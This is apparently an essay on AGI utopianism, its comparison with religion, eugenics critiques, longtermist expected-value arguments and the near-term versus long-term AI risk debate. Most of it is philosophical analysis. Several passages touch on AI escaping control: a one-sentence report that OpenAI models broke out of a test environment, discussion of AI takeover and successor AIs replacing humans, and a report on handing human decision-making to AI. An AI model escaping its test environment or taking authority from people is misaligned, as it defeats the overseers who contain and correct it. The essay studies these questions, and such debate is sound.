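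Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that AGI is a goal, not a tool, and that goals are harder to separate from people's reasons for adopting them. American conservation is a closer parallel in this respect. Madison Grant, whose racist book *The Passing of the Great Race* Hitler admired, helped found the Save the Redwoods League in 1918, and he saw both the trees and the "Nordic race" as noble and in danger of extinction. People still want to protect redwoods, and they can explain why without mentioning race. A goal's eugenic origin no longer counts against it when someone can defend the goal completely and honestly without the eugenic reasons.

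Not all goals for AGI involve judging which minds are better. Hassabis hopes to cure diseases, which does not require ranking anyone. Goertzel wants successors superior to human beings, which does involve such a judgement. Some companies that sell embryo selection for intelligence make a similar judgement. Critics of eugenics can reasonably ask Goertzel and these companies what they mean by "better" and who gets to decide.

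## Utopia, apocalypse and the comparison with religion

The easiest way to judge what AGI's promoters mean by "better" is to look at the futures they have described. Critics call these visions utopian, and often religious. Both descriptions are largely fair, but critics sometimes draw unwarranted conclusions from the comparison with religion.

### Utopianism, optimism and forecasting

Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an imaginary island, punning on the Greek for "no place" and "good place". Utopianism is the belief that people can and should reach a radically better form of life, in which they have ended problems such as poverty or disease rather than eased them. AGI utopianism is the view that AGI could bring about such a life and that this is a main reason to build it.

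An optimist expects much less than a utopian. Someone can think that cancer drugs will keep improving without imagining a world without cancer. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a date or a probability. A person could forecast superintelligence by 2030 and dread it. Evidence can count against a forecast, but with a utopia we also have to ask whether the world it describes would be good, and for whom.

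### What the visions promise

Kurzweil and Bostrom promise the most. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029. He predicts that in the late 2030s tiny robots will enter through the blood vessels and connect our brains to computers, and that by 2045 this will have expanded our intelligence a millionfold.

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as the reader's possible future self, who asks people to conquer ageing and death, enlarge their minds and make intense happiness normal. He gives no dates and "no blueprint for Utopia", and fears that the pursuit of it will bring out the worst in people. But he defines guilt in Utopia as the knowledge that we could have created it sooner, which makes any delay seem morally wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers what would give life meaning once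 machines had made human work unnecessary.

Kurzweil's claim about ageing is the easiest to check. He says that a person who looks after their health now gets back about four months of life expectancy from medical progress for every year they live, and will get back a full year by the mid-2030s. After that, they would gain more than a year for every year they live. American life expectancy at 65 rose by about two years between 2000 and 2019, or a little over one month per year. Careful people may do better than average, but for the average person the gain would have to grow roughly tenfold to reach a full year.

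Altman and Amodei describe more familiar worlds. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought AI systems would probably produce new insights in 2026, and that year's mathematical results have borne this out. He also thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could help to defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. He rejected an overnight Singularity because even geniuses have to wait for cells to grow and clinical trials to finish.

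Amodei also disliked company leaders talking like prophets, and thought it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". He then ended his essay by calling the future it described "a thing of transcendent beauty", and predicted that it would move many people to tears.

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, denies being a utopian. He believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and in taking people as they are. Yet he announces "the good news", holds that more technology can solve every material problem, and thinks the human population could easily pass 50 billion. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, finds the denial implausible. Meyer is right about the scale of Andreessen's hopes, though Andreessen differs from Bostrom in wanting endless growth more than any particular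 kind of life.

The three businessmen disagree sharply about safety. Altman wants to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Amodei thinks the risks are the only obstacle to a good future. Andreessen writes that slowing AI down will cost lives, and calls such deaths a form of murder. Anyone who agreed with him would have to oppose many precautions that Altman and Amodei consider necessary.

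### Paradise and doom in one story

The comparison between technology and religion is older than any of these texts. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that since the Middle Ages Europeans had seen technology as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall, and he treated AI as a recent example. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found a closer match in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect God to replace it soon, and hope to live in the new one with purified bodies. He saw the same pattern in the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected people to escape their bodies by copying their minds into machines.

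Some enthusiasts have made the comparison themselves. Huxley proposed transhumanism as "the religion of the future", and the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church devoted to AI. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in 2021, gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to a civil rights organisation, and announced a revival in 2023 with a couple of thousand followers. The church has so few members that it is poor evidence of what people at OpenAI or Anthropic believe.

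Gebru and Torres apply the comparison with religion to fear as well as hope, since they consider belief in both utopia and apocalypse one of the things that unite the TESCREAL bundle. Becker does the same in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell's (2025) review of the book, quotes Becker's summary of the ideology, which is that once people have aligned the AI and averted the apocalypse, "technology will handle the rest". On this account, people who warn of extinction and people who promise immortality both expect a superhuman power to decide everything. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker described "almost a religious faith" that offers technology billionaires moral absolution, a sense of meaning and an escape from every limit, including death.

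Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reports that people who want to pause AI and people who oppose any limits on it agree that the technology will determine civilisation's fate, while a third camp dismisses both as hype.

That shared belief is enough to produce both stories without religion. Anyone who expects a technology to be extremely powerful, and is unsure whether people can control it, will imagine very good and very bad outcomes. Americans thought about atomic energy this way in the 1950s. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", while schoolchildren practised hiding under their desks in case of nuclear attack. The danger of an attack was real, although Strauss's prediction proved badly wrong. Altman and Andreessen now apply his phrase to intelligence.

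People who share the belief may still oppose each other. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his essay but attacked it for trying to reassure readers, because Mowshowitz thinks things will go badly by default.

### The "techno-utopian approach"

Some existential risk researchers also object to the utopianism in their field. In December 2021, Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp published "Democratising Risk", in which they argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. This approach combined transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being.

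Cremer and Kemp objected in particular to how the field defined its subject. Bostrom counts the failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster, so a researcher who adopts his definition has accepted his utopia before measuring any risk, even though people who don't want to become posthuman also want to avoid extinction. They proposed studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of what humanity should become, and giving many more people a say.

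Effective altruists reacted to the paper in very different ways, according to Cremer. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Some disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others told Cremer and Kemp that no such approach existed and then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars said privately that critics of the movement's central figures might lose access to its money. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. MacAskill replied that he was sorry about their experience and would be glad to fund further criticism. In 2022, effective altruists held a contest for critics with $100,000 in prizes.

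This is one side's account, and the reviewers are anonymous. If it is accurate, it is stronger evidence of a problem with patronage than of a religion. Junior researchers who depended on a few rich donors would feel similar pressure in other fields. The movement also pays people to attack its doctrines, which would be unusual for a religion.

### Successors and "digital eugenics"

If the goal is a posthuman future, what happens to humans matters a great deal. Torres addressed this in a 2025 article for bioethicists, "If artificial superintelligence were to cause our extinction, would that be so bad?"

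Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone, including most people who would prefer a world without humans, agrees that the process would be terrible if a superintelligence murdered us all. People disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the harm done in the process. Others think the world would also lose everything that future people would have enjoyed and achieved. "Pro-extinctionists" think our absence would be an improvement. Torres suggests that some versions of transhumanism and longtermism belong in this last group, because their supporters want posthumans to take our place.

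Some researchers do expect AI to succeed humans. Moravec called intelligent robots our "mind children" and expected them to displace us, and in 2023 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Maréchal (2026) goes much further in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, attributing the hope for a "worthy successor" to a "cult of AI" that she believes has captured the large technology companies. A few prominent examples are not enough to support a claim about the whole industry.

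Torres also calls the wish to replace biological people with digital ones "digital eugenics". This stretches the word "eugenics", since eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity and a machine would have no human genes. The wish resembles eugenics in ranking some kinds of beings above others, as does Goertzel's hope for superior successors.

The philosopher Murilo Vilaça objected to the label in a 2026 reply, partly because Torres had cited an article by him and Andrea Lavazza in a footnote criticising digital eugenics. Vilaça and Lavazza had concluded that if extinction were already imminent and irreversible, it would be better to think about creating silicon-based successors, which might preserve something of human value, than to do nothing. Vilaça is right that he and Lavazza do not fit Torres's description of digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether.

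Vilaça also accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of the whole. In his view, Torres reduces transhumanists to two texts by Bostrom. That is thin evidence about a movement that includes both socialists and libertarians, though Torres referred only to "versions" of transhumanism. Vilaça is less convincing when he says that Torres neglected earlier research. He found 259 results on Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework", but that doesn't show that any of them answers Torres's question.

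In 2025 Vilaça and Nicholas Agar, the defender of liberal eugenics, argued that superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat. Conservationists can raise money for pandas more easily than for beetles, and most people can picture Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, more easily than a danger with no villain. Because people can worry about only so much, Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance", a deliberate effort to notice the threats that exotic ones cause us to overlook, and they would divide our worry according to the evidence. That is good advice, but being easy to picture does not make a threat less likely. The evidence has also changed since they wrote, now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment.

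### Handing decisions to AI

People could also give machines control of the world without dying out. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Wang argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

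Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sensible, but it leaves out many decisions in between. A system that decides who receives a disability benefit is both completing a task and governing the people who apply. Amodei discussed such decisions in his own essay. He thought that AI systems could assist judges, though not replace them. He also mentioned a future economy in which AI systems would give people resources according to the systems' own criteria for what to reward. He presented this as one of several possibilities, all with many problems, but it would give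 AI far more authority over people than driving a car does. Altman and Wang run competing AI businesses, so their statements are weak evidence of how much authority they would refuse to give their own models.

### When a belief resembles a religion

Critics of AGI utopianism sometimes treat its resemblance to religion as a sign that it is false. The astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the Big Bang theory partly because it reminded him of the Book of Genesis, and a Catholic priest, Georges Lemaître, had been one of the first to propose it. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most astronomers accepted the theory. But the followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and were disappointed. Both beliefs resembled scripture, so nobody could have used the resemblance to decide which to accept.

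In reply to Torres, Brennan defends the hope for a radically better future as secular. People can want to abolish a disease, or even death, without believing in anything supernatural. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a world without it would have sounded like heaven to most people in earlier centuries.

Kurzweil's predictions can be judged on ordinary evidence, and Becker is most persuasive when he relies on it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever* with the same title as Amodei's essay, Becker (2025) argues that Kurzweil chose historical milestones that make progress appear to accelerate, leaving out gunpowder and Newton's physics. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, but by the end, maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

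Becker also gives an example of what can happen when people extend a trend too far. In 1960 researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a formula to two thousand years of population growth:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It gives 2.8 billion for 1960, close to the true figure of about 3 billion, and infinity for 13 November 2026. The researchers knew that growth would slow down, and it began to do so within a few years. When the day came, about 8 billion people were alive.

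AI could run into a similar limit, because more computing power brings diminishing returns. Becker cites a 2022 study in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in weather forecasting, chess and other tasks. Altman described much the same relationship in February 2025, when he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore multiplies the cost by the same amount. He is optimistic because he expects the value of each gain to grow faster than its cost. If a gain multiplies the cost by ten and the benefit by twenty, it is a good investment, but if it multiplies the benefit by only three, the money will eventually run out. We cannot judge which case is more realistic from a comparison with the Book of Revelation.

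Enthusiasts and sceptics have both made bad forecasts. I. J. Good expected that by 1978 computers would be able to design better computers, and in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty. But Becker also quotes a 2024 warning by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that another "AI winter", a long period of stalled progress, might come soon, and progress has sped up since then. In 1999 Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029. That date no longer looks eccentric, though by his account 80% of the experts at a Stanford conference on the prediction thought human-level AI would take at least a century.

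The claim that a belief is dangerous needs its own evidence, because some false beliefs are harmless and people can use true ones badly. Farrell compares AI's believers with the Calvinists, whose fear of damnation, the sociologist Max Weber argued, made them work and save and so helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell thinks that visions of superintelligence may similarly have helped people to build models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. Maréchal calls the beliefs "bonkers" and dangerous, but much of her evidence concerns what Musk has done with his money and influence, and a man with more than $900 billion can do a lot of damage whether or not he believes in the Singularity.

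Becker gives better reasons to worry. Kurzweil writes that we will fill the universe with our intelligence, not that we might choose to. This implies that nobody can change the course of technology, and therefore that nobody is to blame for its results.

Faith in a future machine can also affect what people do about present problems, such as climate change. Becker told Hendrix that Altman had suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for a solution. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thinks the world will miss its climate goals anyway, and would use more energy to reach AGI sooner. Becker replies that we already have most of the technology we need and that the hard part is political persuasion. If he is right, a superintelligence could still fail to get governments to act, and building it would have added carbon dioxide to the air.

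## Longtermism: how future people are weighed against present ones

Schmidt would accept missing climate goals now for the sake of a machine that might help more later. Longtermists argue more generally that later benefits deserve great weight because the people alive today may be a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. Torres thinks this argument could justify neglecting or even harming the living.

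### Weak and strong longtermism

In its weak form, longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well. Someone can accept this and still give most of their money to people who are poor today. Strong longtermism is the view that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do now. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the strong view, and by "far future" they mean everything from about a century onwards. The core of their argument runs:

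1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it, and extra good lives make the world better.
3. We should judge an action by its expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together.
4. Some actions today would change the chance of an outcome that lasts for a very long time.
5. The best of these actions have a far larger expected benefit than anything we could do for people in the next hundred years.

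The fourth premise is a response to doubt about whether we can help people in the year 5000, since the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable. Extinction is different because it would be permanent. The rule of a dictator who handed power to an obedient superintelligence might be permanent too.

For the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the number of future people. Their main one is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines. The smallest is 10^14, which assumes that humans stay on Earth, last a million years like a typical mammal species, and number 10 billion per century. They then compare malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, with several other ways of spending money. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, or added to the future, per $100.

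| Use of $100 | If 10^24 people are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If humans stay on Earth, AI safety is the only option in the table that saves more lives per dollar than the nets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001% instead, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money spent on nets. They call that combination of figures unreasonable, but concede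 that this is contentious.

The conclusion is also narrower than its name suggests. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to spending by societies and individuals and to career choices, in a world that spends very little on such risks. They are not sure it would still hold if governments already spent a tenth of global income on the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal version of the view, and leave open whether we should base nearly all our choices on the far future.

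### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The most famous calculation is older. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That makes 10^16 future lives. He then considered a cut in extinction risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−8:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

On this reckoning, such a tiny reduction is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives.

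Torres illustrated the result with a choice between two buttons, one that saves a billion living people from electrocution and one that makes an existential catastrophe very slightly less likely. By Bostrom's figures, the second button is better if it cuts the risk by more than one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. In a passage Brennan quotes, Torres objects that longtermist reasoning implies doing everything we can to ensure that future people exist, "including at the cost of neglecting or harming current-day people".

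Neglecting present people follows fairly directly, since anyone who presses the second button lets a billion people die. Harming them requires a further premise, that we may injure some people to benefit others. Bostrom did not assert that premise. He offered his rule of minimising existential risk as a guide for acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, which leaves room for other duties. Greaves and MacAskill's comparison covers only far-future benefits that we can get without doing net harm in the next century.

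The size of the future is also an argument against rushing to build AGI. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. Someone who agreed with him would have little reason to accept even a small extra risk of extinction to get superintelligence a decade sooner.

### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

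The most damaging quotation critics use comes from the doctoral thesis of Beckstead (2013), a philosopher who helped develop longtermism at Oxford. He wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

The passage is an example in a discussion of ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness benefits the child, but also the child's parents, future employer and everyone they affect in turn. Beckstead suggested that over a long time these indirect effects could matter more than the child's own benefit. He thought that saving people in rich countries might have larger ripple effects because they innovate more and produce more at work. He also said that reducing animals' suffering in factory farms would do little to shape the far future, so he now considered it much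 less important by comparison. He had said earlier that he was asking only how good various outcomes would be, not about justice, special obligations or how much the present generation should sacrifice.

The phrase "other things being equal" also sets aside differences in cost. In 2021 the American Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, almost 3,000 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Some ways of saving American lives are much cheaper than that, but the gap is so large that the passage gives donors little reason to move money from Malawi to the United States. Beckstead gave a tenth of his graduate stipend to charities working on global poverty, according to someone who corresponded with him at the time.

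This context rules out the worst reading, but the passage is still objectionable. Beckstead ranks the importance of saving people's lives by how much they produce, which is uncomfortably close to Galton's "civic usefulness". He was ranking the effects of saving people, not their worth, but that distinction might not reassure people in poor countries. The reasoning is also weak by longtermist standards. Beckstead admits that nobody knows how much the ripple effects of ordinary actions shape the distant future, or whether those effects are good. If the greatest dangers come from new technology, faster innovation in rich countries could easily make the future worse.

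Torres argued that longtermism is committed to giving to the rich instead of the extremely poor, and that this reinforces racial subordination. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, answered in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021) that longtermists may fund scientists in rich countries, but the intended beneficiaries are future generations everywhere. He is right about the intention, but the money still goes first to people in rich countries, and future generations can't object if it achieves nothing.

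### Whether it is good to create people

In his sum, Bostrom counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject this. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have not lost anything. The 10^16 lives that never begin would then not make extinction any worse.

A related position, the asymmetry, is that we have no moral reason to create happy people, but strong reasons not to create people whose lives would be miserable. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen describes this as a widely held intuition. The asymmetry is awkward because, if happy lives add nothing and miserable ones count against the future, any future with some miserable people in it looks worse than an empty one.

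Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about creating people. They reply that longtermists can also try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. A dictatorship run by a superintelligence might govern trillions of people, and their welfare would matter whether or not it was good to create them. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument from extinction to tyranny, and we cannot use Bostrom's calculation to work out how much preventing tyranny is worth.

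Another way to avoid the conclusion is to give future lives less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill say that even this modest rate would defeat their argument. Most philosophers think it is wrong to value people less because of when they live, but economists are more divided. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

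### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky invented "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In the dialogue, an unarmed man asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, so the mugger offers him ten trillion times what is in the wallet. By expected value, Pascal should hand over the wallet. However low a probability Pascal gives, the mugger can offset it by promising a larger reward.

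Greaves and MacAskill give a less far-fetched version of Pascal's mugging, in which you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. Brennan notes that philosophers in these communities generally treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to solve, not as advice.

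It is hard to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose you are certain to save a thousand people, and someone offers to lower your chance by 1% of its current value in exchange for saving ten times as many. That looks like a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after 2,000 of them, your chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. To avoid this outcome, you must refuse one of the trades, even though it would lower your chance only slightly and multiply the number saved by ten. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that theories on which you should refuse also have strange consequences.

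A more practical reply is that the probabilities are not so small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People already act on smaller probabilities, such as when they wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Belfield points out that Toby Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and thinks the right policies might reduce the risk by 1–10%.

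These replies work better for governments than for individuals, because a donor can only slightly raise the chance of an arms control treaty. On the same figures, someone who gives $10,000 for AI safety has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. The gift may still be sensible, but comparing its odds to a cyclist's doesn't justify it.

Even if the odds are reasonable, donors may misunderstand what the future needs. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of speeding up science and might have spread Christianity by force instead. They reply that we must act on the evidence we have, and that we can also pay for research or save money until we know more. The medieval example is a good reason to prefer research and saving, and to distrust anyone confident enough about the far future to use force.

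### Limits on harming people

Torres argues that longtermists must be willing to do horrendous things to prevent extinction, such as destroying Germany with nuclear weapons. Belfield answers that this is an old objection to every theory that judges actions by their results, and that longtermists need not hold such a theory. They can believe both that future people matter enormously and that it is wrong to murder anyone on their behalf.

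Greaves and MacAskill argue that people who accept moral limits should still be strong longtermists. In their view, we ought to choose one of the best options when an enormous amount of good is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and no serious moral limit rules it out. They note that we already expect people to give up luxuries during a war, which is a bigger sacrifice than choosing a different charity.

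In a footnote, they consider whether the same reasoning would excuse the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term results. They say it would not, because the rule against such acts is absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. The first reason is much stronger, since revolutionaries have often been certain that there was no other way.

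Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* rejects the principle that high stakes make moral limits insignificant. Other philosophers object to adding up small benefits at all. In T. M. Scanlon's example, a technician trapped in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many millions are watching. Similarly, each of Bostrom's 10^16 future people would gain only a one-in-100-million better chance of living, while a child without a malaria net may lose her whole life.

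Greaves and MacAskill reply that soldiers and voters also do very little for any one person, yet sometimes have a duty to act. But they concede that a donor, unlike a soldier or voter, might be giving up a chance to save many identified lives. Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown that views like Scanlon's are clearly mistaken.

### Thorstad's model

Wilkinson (2023) says in *How to neglect the long term* that various critics reject longtermism on moral grounds without looking closely at the facts. By contrast, David Thorstad, who compiled the record of effective altruists' contacts with race science, accepts expected value and the importance of future lives in *High risk, low reward*, and asks how long humanity is likely to survive.

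Suppose that each century of human life has value v, and that in every century we face the same risk r of extinction. We enjoy this century's value only if we survive it, which has probability 1 − r. We reach the end of the next century with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

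Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we do survive, we get this century's value plus the value of the future after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains us no more than one century, because the next century carries the same risk.

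Bostrom multiplied the cut in risk by all the lives there could be over a billion years. But under this model, if the risk stays at 20% per century, our chance of lasting even fifty centuries is about one in 70,000. With a billion people per century, the same cut of one millionth of a percentage point is worth about 50 lives, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's calculation.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% for a few centuries and then falls to a much lower level for good. Thorstad calculates what we would gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

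| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Reducing a high risk of catastrophe is astronomically valuable only if the period of danger is short and the future after it is very safe. Longtermists therefore have a non-religious reason to combine predictions of doom with predictions of paradise.

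Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such safety unconvincing. Settling Mars, which Musk wants to do partly as insurance, would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would have little trouble defeating a few Martian colonists. Growing wisdom might also reduce the danger, but nobody has explained how it would do so by a factor of hundreds.

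He leaves out the reason that matters most in this dispute, which is that a well-designed superintelligence might manage all the other risks for us. Longtermists can also reply that they don't need to be sure the danger will fall. If there is a 1% chance that it lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century, that possibility alone makes the same cut worth about 160 centuries. The reply is correct, but it makes the case depend on an unlikely scenario with an enormous benefit, which is what worried people about Pascal's mugging.

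### The case for people already alive

We can leave future generations out of the calculation. About 8 billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction in their lifetimes by 0.1 percentage points would save 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million of them in expectation.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley developed this case for the American government in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster would kill at least 5 billion people at 17% or more over a century. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

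They propose a programme of vaccines, early detection of new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. If the programme cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Officials routinely put a dollar value on lives saved when they assess road safety. Even at the lowest official figure of $7 million per life, and with a steep discount for later benefits, the programme would be worth $646 billion. About four-fifths of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

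The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which they support with little more than their judgement that it would be easy to achieve. But the programme would break even at about 0.06 points, and part of the case doesn't require guesses about extinction. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and preventing one in five such pandemics would by itself justify the spending on pandemics.

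Shulman and Thornley also agree with Torres that a government which treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay people to live permanently in sealed colonies so that they could rebuild civilisation. Most voters would reject this, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

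Their argument refutes the claim that people worry about extinction only because they value the unborn above the living. Even critics who dismiss AI takeover could support most of the programme, because AI research accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and the combined risk without AI would still be about 8% per century.

The critics still have a strong objection about priorities. If people in every country count, a $400 billion programme that cuts the risk of losing 5 billion lives by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. Nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at that price, and some parts of the programme are surely much better value than the average. But a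 donor who cares only about people alive today, wherever they live, would probably buy the nets first. To justify putting the whole programme ahead of nets, longtermists would still have to count future people.

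## "Near-term" and "long-term": what the distinction runs together

Researchers have usually called human extinction from AI a "long-term" risk and biased decisions by AI a "near-term" one, yet Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes rests mainly on the interests of people alive today. The researchers who focus on each risk disagree about when serious harm will come, as the labels suggest, but also about how powerful AI must be to cause it, how certain it is, how large it could be, and whose suffering should take priority.

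### What the labels can mean

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected other researchers' definitions of the two terms and found four dimensions in them:

- **Capabilities:** whether the harm comes from existing systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well researchers understand the harm.
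- **Extremity:** how large it is.

All four are matters of degree. One definition Prunkl and Whittlestone examined switches dimensions, describing near-term issues as those society faces today and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. It leaves out the damage that today's systems might do over several decades. They think researchers have neglected such damage, for example the possibility that unfair algorithms will make some inequalities irreversible.

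A fifth question is who bears the harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who gives priority to the worst-off will probably work on fairness, however certain or large they think the various harms are. A forecast of superintelligence in 2028 might not change that person's priorities.

Researchers who mix up these questions can argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was not a threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was close. The real disagreement was about how much it mattered to work on the problem so early, and whether such work could achieve anything. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. He thought early work could not achieve anything, an objection that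 would apply even if the danger were enormous.

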